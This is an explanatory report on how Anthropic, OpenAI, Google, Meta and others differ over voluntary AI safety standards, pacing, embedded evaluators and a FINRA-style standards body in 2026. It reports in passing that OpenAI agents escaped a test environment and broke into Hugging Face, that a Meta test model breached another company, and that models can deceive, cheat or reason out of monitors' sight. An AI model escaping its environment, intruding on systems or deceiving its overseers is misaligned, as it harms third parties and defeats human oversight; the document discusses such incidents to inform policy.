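# How AI Developers Differ on Industry Coordination and Voluntary Standards

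## What are AI developers negotiating about?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the second half of 2026, American frontier developers negotiated with each other and with the White House about common safety rules: how to test a model before its release, who should check a company's precautions, and whether competitors should agree to improve their models more slowly. CNN reported in mid-September, in a story carried by Scripps News, that there were few industry standards or regulations for AI models or for how companies test them. Most of the talk has therefore concerned voluntary standards, which are written requirements that companies adopt though no law makes them.

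In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named two developments that made the talks urgent. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was a security test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm would do.

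### The parties

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei is its chief executive.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman runs it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote the July 2026 proposal for a standards body.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models under Mark Zuckerberg.
- SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company. It used to be xAI, and some reports still use the old name.
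- Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services, and invested early and heavily in OpenAI.
- Amazon rents out computing power, trains models of its own and has a large investment in Anthropic.
- Nvidia develops no leading chatbot but designs the chips on which most of the others train their models.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI are among the main Chinese developers. They have no seat in the American talks, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came close to the best American ones in July 2026.

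### Five things that the debate runs together

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that there was "no consensus among them" on standards and guardrails. That may be fair overall, but "standards", "oversight" and "slowing down" cover at least five separate proposals, which would require very different things of a company.

Shared test methods are agreed ways of measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks (scored sets of tasks) and class any model above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would, for example, measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack or check whether it tries to get around its own safety guardrails. Hassabis wanted the tests updated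 perhaps every quarter. Eventually the body would write tests that developers had not seen, to prevent companies from tuning their models to them. The science of testing is still immature. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and that results carry unreported uncertainty.

An outside audit examines the company rather than the model, to check whether the company does what it has promised. In Amodei's version, embedded evaluators from an independent organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have ongoing access much like an employee's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report, lists offices, access badges and company laptops among the practical details. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished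 models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.

Incident reporting rules set out what a company must disclose, and to whom, after an AI system does something harmful or unintended, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want the body they are planning, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write such rules, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the news site The Information. Governments can also set up incident reporting, and in September 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China.

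Another proposal would limit the rate of progress. Several developers would agree to improve their models more slowly than they could, which the companies call "pacing" and others call a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's example is a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Altman also endorsed pacing, and expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be. Pre-release testing alone does not limit the rate of progress, because a developer can keep using a model internally to build the next one while a 30-day review delays its release.

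A pause would stop development of the most advanced models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to require a pause by law and to make the most advanced AI illegal. No leading American developer is offering to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legal speed limits but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

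A company can support one measure and oppose another without contradicting itself. Anthropic backs audits and speed limits but rejects a pause. Meta's chief executive signed a September accord that provides for outside auditors, yet he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Hassabis's July proposal is mostly about testing, with a coordinated slowdown held in reserve in case the situation becomes serious enough. Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, but he cautioned that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

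### Voluntary standards, laws and safety frameworks

Unlike a law, which binds even companies that dislike it and lets the state punish a breach, a voluntary standard binds only the companies that adopt it, and they can usually drop it later with only some embarrassment. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explained that the signatories cannot enforce it in court, although President Trump described it as "morally binding".

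Voluntary measures can later become mandatory. The accord's text allows that its measures might become law. Hassabis wanted to start with voluntary reviews and, once the tests had proved effective, require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the US market. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now directs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones.

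A voluntary arrangement does not have to be public, either. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House lets developers submit models for government review up to 30 days before release, but it has not published which models qualify or how the review works. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked the president to publish the review framework.

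Most companies already have their own safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company promises that if a model crosses the threshold for that capability, certain protections will be in place before it develops or deploys the model further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the usual protections as information security (mainly against theft of the model), deployment safeguards, and accountability practices inside the firm.

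Each company writes its own safety framework and can change it alone, so these documents are not standards in the formal sense. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines an international standard as one developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. Two firms may set different thresholds for the same danger, so a model that triggers extra safeguards at one might not at the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

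A company can also have a legally required policy alongside a voluntary one. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Anthropic wrote one document for the law and kept its own policy as well, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### How a self-regulatory body works

A self-regulatory body is a middle option between a company's own policy and a government regulator. The industry funds it to write rules for its members and check that they follow them. Hassabis's example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and settles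 disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Its force comes from the fact that firms cannot simply stay out. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes Mark Thomas, an advocate of copying the model for AI, on the essentials: membership is mandatory, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct the body or veto its actions. The rules bind members like law. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. (The Foundation itself considers FINRA unconstitutional, an objection that could follow the model into AI.)

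Because FINRA is funded by the firms it regulates, its governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can erode as the outside governors acquire their own conflicts of interest. Critics think FINRA is too lenient in practice. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance.

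The comparison with FINRA fails on product testing, the point that matters most for AI. FINRA oversees firms and the people who work in them, and rarely approves a new product before it goes on sale. The proposed AI body would test the product itself. In the design the Cato Institute (2026) describes, accredited evaluators would test a frontier model before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The self-regulatory body could demand repairs or recommend that a model lose its certification, but a federal agency would make the final decision on anything that could keep a model off the market. This is closer to how governments approve medicines or aircraft. It is also harder, because developers keep changing their models after a test and the findings may themselves be dangerous. A frontier AI test could easily produce a national security secret, which, as Nguyen and colleagues observe,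 no FINRA examination has ever done.

The leading developers disagreed about which existing institution AI oversight should be modeled on. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) matched each chief executive with a different one. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency able to block a release from the start; Hassabis wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA); and Altman looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with an international forum under US leadership. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which their three companies later planned, is modeled on FINRA. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going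 ahead without government oversight, so SAFA would lack the kind of supervisor that gives FINRA much of its authority.

### Earlier joint efforts

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as security testing before release and sharing information about risks.

Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that its aims at launch were to promote safety research and standards, support independent evaluation and develop best practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum still describes its work as best practices, research and information sharing. It supports the development of standards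 rather than enforcing them on its members.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The sixteen included Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, a broader group than in any of the American arrangements of 2026. METR counted twelve published policies by March 2025.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **14 July:** Hassabis publishes his proposal for a US standards body. He hopes to see it running before the end of the year, he tells Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).
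- **17 July:** Bloomberg reports that the White House is reviewing a plan for such a body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop.
- **By 21 July:** Chris Fall resigns as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, after about three months in the post.
- **Summer:** Zuckerberg advises Trump by telephone against a standards body, Politico later reports. A draft executive order stalls.
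- **Early September:** An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning about the dangers of AI.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse its direction the same day.
- **15 September:** OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
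- **24 September:** The Information reports the plan for SAFA.
- **29 September:** Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attend without signing.
- **November:** Amodei publishes his second essay, with an outline for legislation that includes speed limits.
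- **2 December:** Mowshowitz writes that embedded evaluators have so far received less than the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.
- **End of 2026 or early 2027:** The three companies' target for launching SAFA.

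## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google want from coordination?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want outsiders to check a small class of very capable models, and that none wants a broad crackdown on AI. They disagree about who should have the final say, whether rules should limit the speed of development or only require tests of the resulting models, and how much a company should do before its rivals agree to do the same.

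### Google: test the models first

Demis Hassabis published his proposal for a US-led standards body while he was still running Google DeepMind. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), he thought an intense commercial and geopolitical race was making AI more dangerous and that developers were not giving themselves enough time to get it right.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would mainly test models in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The AI industry would pay for it and a federal agency would supervise it, as with FINRA. At first the body would consult AI companies on test design. Staffing could become the hard part once it starts writing secret tests, because many of the people who can devise tests that Google's and OpenAI's researchers have not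 anticipated already work for those companies.

Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other leading labs agreed with him in broad terms and that he was getting "very positive" signals from the administration. The plan later stalled in the White House.

Hassabis still kept a coordinated slowdown as a fallback when Google republished the proposal in September among the first essays of its new DeepMind Institute, as Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reported. In another essay in the collection, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two safety researchers at DeepMind, worry that new designs will do more of their reasoning internally, where no monitor can read it. They suggest limiting how much sequential computation a model may perform without leaving a legible trace, or requiring developers to prove that they can monitor a less transparent model equally well.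 Their suggestion is not Google policy, since the institute expects its contributors to disagree, but a standards body could adopt it as a technical rule.

Hassabis has since argued for an international standards body, which would be broader than an American one. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, he called recent attacks by AI agents early warning shots and said the world would need such a body sooner or later, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026). He wanted it to be flexible and proportionate to the risk, to avoid stifling innovation.

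It is unclear how far Hassabis speaks for the people who now build Google's models. In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as head of Google DeepMind, while Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that Google would keep humans overseeing the use of AI to improve AI, which is a safeguard but not a promise to slow down.

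### Anthropic: binding law and a slower pace

Anthropic used to ask governments mainly for transparency, and it supported state disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that stricter rules would probably target the wrong risks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he admitted that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. Under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could go to things that turned out to matter very little.

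By June Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten computer security. He wanted a regulator like the one for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

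Anthropic published a draft framework with the essay, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it. The rules would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

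None of this would directly limit how fast a company improves its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed such a limit on 12 September, after the summer's acceleration and the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on having something useful to do with the time. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the day. He compared safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment (making models reliably pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Developers could also use the time to run their operations more carefully, test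 more thoroughly and learn what goes on inside the models.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

He begins with embedded evaluators because every later promise depends on them. A company that agrees to slow down has to trust that its competitors are slowing down too, but it can learn little about how they train their models from the finished products. Evaluators inside each company could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.

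Amodei next proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted them to start on the standards immediately, alongside legislation, because laws take time. Some kinds of agreement on pace would need government support, including relief from competition law. He also accepted that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can safely slow down.

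The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements in four levels of difficulty. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is the easiest, a speed limit on self-improving AI is third, and a full pause is the hardest. He thought a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

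The New Indian Express makes a good objection to the speed limit. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell the difference inside an American company, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting them into a Chinese one.

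In his November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He also explained that he takes unilateral steps because he thinks good practice spreads through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He concedes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because, in his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence while setting a safety standard that is far too low.

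### OpenAI: start now, and accept some delay

OpenAI became interested in coordination through its own accident, the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its model training. He then told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

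OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition by employees of the leading AI laboratories who wanted the industry to be able to slow down deliberately. Its 1,134 signatories included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who also signed, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Amodei signed as well, and Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

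On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman posted that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and promised that "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). Critics have since judged OpenAI against that promise.

Within days, Altman followed with a longer statement that named two catastrophes to avoid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. One is humanity losing control of the future to AI, and the other is one person, company or country using AI to gain extraordinary power over everyone else. He thought the older safety frameworks had focused too much on releasing finished models, and that developers now had to make the process of building them safe.

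Altman's main example was the safety case, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI now writes one before any large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Altman acknowledged that safety cases and monitoring have real downsides, but he thought pacing was well worth them. He also said that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

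Altman welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for every company. But OpenAI would not wait for Congress or for an exemption from antitrust law, Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). Coordination with other countries was the only area where Altman clearly wanted official help.

### Where the three companies differ

| | Google (Hassabis) | Anthropic (Amodei) | OpenAI (Altman) |
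|---|---|---|---|
| Who should be in charge? | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A government regulator with power to block a release | Companies now; a federal framework later; a US-led forum for international questions |
| Voluntary or binding? | Voluntary reviews, then mandatory ones once the tests work | Binding law, with voluntary standards until it passes | Voluntary action now, and consistent federal requirements |
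| Limits on speed? | Only if the danger becomes serious | Yes, by law, especially for AI that improves itself | Slower progress as a cost of safety checks |
| Alone or together? | Mainly together, through the standards body | Evaluators alone; rate limits together | Evaluators and safety cases alone; international rules together |
| Embedded evaluators by early December 2026 | No team announced | Six METR staff with broad access | Four organisations with narrower access |

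Hassabis and Amodei disagree less about government than they seem to. The body Hassabis proposes could eventually have the power to keep a model off the American market, and Amodei would let private organisations do the testing. They differ mostly about timing. Amodei wants the power to block releases to exist from the start, while Hassabis wants proof that the tests work before anyone depends on them. Both positions have merit, because early tests may be poor and a voluntary review cannot stop a company that dislikes the result.

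The difference over testing and speed matters more. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovene report, pointed out that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released. A review in the 30 days before launch might not have reached it in time. Altman's safety cases and Amodei's evaluators could have reached it, because both cover training and internal use. Hassabis's plan would also need to cover internal use to deal with the kind of accident that prompted the autumn's talks.

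Altman and Amodei both talk about "pacing" but mean somewhat different things by it. Altman describes a set of precautions that happen to take time, so his version would hardly slow OpenAI down if it learned to write safety cases very quickly. Amodei wants those precautions and also a limit on the rate of progress itself, which a company could not avoid by completing the precautions faster. He therefore needs an agreement with competitors, while Altman can start without one.

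### What became of the embedded evaluators?

OpenAI had tried a small version of this before anyone made a pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company-issued devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted.

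Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received offices, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove a few kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the decision. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues in alignment research.

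Only some of Anthropic's outside evaluators have these rights. The company has three levels of access, and METR was at first the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit at the lowest level, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

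In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six independent researchers are not many for a company of Anthropic's size. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. The six researchers, he said, will have access to as many documents as an employee and will spend much of their time keeping up. He advised treating their findings as the results of a pilot.

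OpenAI followed on 16 November with a safety agreement with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

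The assessors at OpenAI are studying serious subjects and can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But they work under tighter restrictions than METR does at Anthropic, and their position hardly resembles an employee's. Apollo's six researchers have four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to, though they can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

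Publication is also more restricted. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports a finding. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

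Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the promise. OpenAI told critics that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This position is reasonable for a first phase, though Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a company could grant broader access.

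Google does not appear to have announced an embedded team. It has signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The day after signing, Google said it would voluntarily give the US government access to a new model before anyone else. In August it announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluations, in which secure computing environments protect both the model and the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented this as a way to build trust in tests of proprietary models. These measures fit Hassabis's emphasis on testing models, but they do not let outsiders watch how Google trains them.

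### Self-interest and evidence of real cost

Sceptics can easily question Anthropic's timing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering, and a reputation for responsibility might help to sell the shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits whoever is ahead, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

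A call for everyone to slow down together is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence. Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Berkowitz noted that this ended hopes of a blockbuster offering. It is the clearest commercial sacrifice that any of the three companies has made, but the explanation is Altman's own, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait after a highly publicised security failure. Pausing training after the breach was also a sacrifice, though Altman said that the incident had forced it. Anthropic did not delay its own offering, and Karpf (2026) remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to postpone it.

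The charge about reputation is harder to assess because Amodei openly relies on reputation, and his race to the top works only if safety helps a company recruit staff and win customers. Karpf denies that moral concern and self-interest can coincide in this way, and thinks the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself. The embedded evaluators are a fair test of this disagreement. OpenAI copied Anthropic's idea within hours, as Amodei's theory predicts, but then delivered a weaker version. Karpf's objection also applies to Anthropic's stronger version, because METR can only publish what it finds, whereas bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank.

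A third suspicion is that the companies are trying to head off stricter law. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's June framework doesn't fit that charge very well, because it would exempt small developers, whom such rules usually hurt, and would let the government block Anthropic's own products. The suspicion that companies want to head off stricter law is more plausible for purely voluntary arrangements, which are easy to join and give legislators a reason to wait.

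Sacks's dare is still a useful standard. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access, and OpenAI has done so to a lesser degree while adding safety cases to its training. Both steps carry some commercial risk, since companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. But neither access nor safety cases show whether a company is improving its models more slowly, or by how much. Public evidence suggests that Google is moving quickly. It has released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, and Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

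## Why do Meta, SpaceXAI and others resist a common standard?

Mark Zuckerberg replied to Amodei in a post on X on 15 September, three days after *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out. He argued that AI laboratories don't need an agreement because each already has good reason to be careful. MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, a Reuters report, described the post as a break with the leaders who wanted to slow down together. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also reportedly objected to the standards body that Hassabis proposed, but their reasons only partly overlap with Zuckerberg's.

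### Zuckerberg's argument

The post rests on three premises:

1. People will not use agents that ignore what they ask, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will lose customers.
2. A laboratory whose model causes harm faces "significant liability".
3. Every laboratory can slow its own work, hire outside evaluators and limit risky research without waiting for its competitors.

If all three hold, each company has both the motive and the means to work at a safe pace, and an industry-wide pact adds little. Zuckerberg's main example was Muse, an AI agent whose release Meta delayed for several months to work on its security. Meta did not ask anyone else to wait. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," he wrote, as quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

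He did agree with Amodei about independent evaluators, which he called "industry best practice". He said Meta already used them in several areas, and he wanted more of them, with more varied backgrounds. He also said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself, and that other laboratories could do the same.

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, sets out the philosophy behind the post. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while everyone else goes without. He wants to give it to everyone, so that people's agents check one another. He argues that one person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost any system, but that if everybody had such a tool, defenders would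 use it to find and repair the weaknesses. On this view, a body that decides when the public may have a model could help create the concentration of power he fears.

Zuckerberg supports some shared arrangements. In the essay, he proposes that developers give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and technical staff to help secure critical systems. Meta's independent directors are to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He also thinks an industry-wide version of this process would be helpful.

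### Can customers tell which model is dangerous?

Customers punish failures they notice. If an agent books the wrong flight or leaks private photos, the customer will complain or leave, and a company that wants billions of users has to care about that.

Many of the risks in this debate fall on people other than the customer. Zuckerberg wants agents to share their users' goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. Tech Policy Press asked what happens if those users value bullying, harassment and misinformation. An agent that helps with any of these may fully satisfy its user, and victims who aren't customers can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

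Other failures happen before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In a similar incident at Meta, a contractor gave a model in testing access to the internet and it breached another company, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg's essay on AI risk appeared only days later (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

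Zuckerberg goes further in the essay, arguing that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will by then have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because people would not otherwise trust the agents. But the popularity of Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not settle whether they served their users' interests. Billions of people use them, yet in 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states alleging that it had designed them to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

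Meta can reasonably reply that customers need not inspect a model themselves if outside evaluators do it for them, and Zuckerberg supports such evaluators. News of a serious accident also spreads, as OpenAI found, and can cost a company business even when no customer was hurt. But buyers can use evaluations to choose between companies only if the evaluations are comparable. If Meta and Google each pick their own evaluators, tests and pass marks, a buyer can't learn much from a clean report on one model about how it compares with the other. A common standard would help the market work as Zuckerberg expects.

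### Does liability reach the largest harms?

The threat of a lawsuit can work well for harms of moderate size. The victim has to show who caused the damage and collect from a company that can pay, which is realistic when an AI agent empties a bank account.

The incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company cannot lose more than its $1 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. Economists call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof". In the extreme case that worries Amodei and Musk, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue the company.

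Even a large settlement can be affordable. PPC Land reported that Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in a single quarter, so the $18 billion settlement equals less than a month of that revenue. It is still a large sum and might well change how Meta designs products for children, but it came long after children had started using the services.

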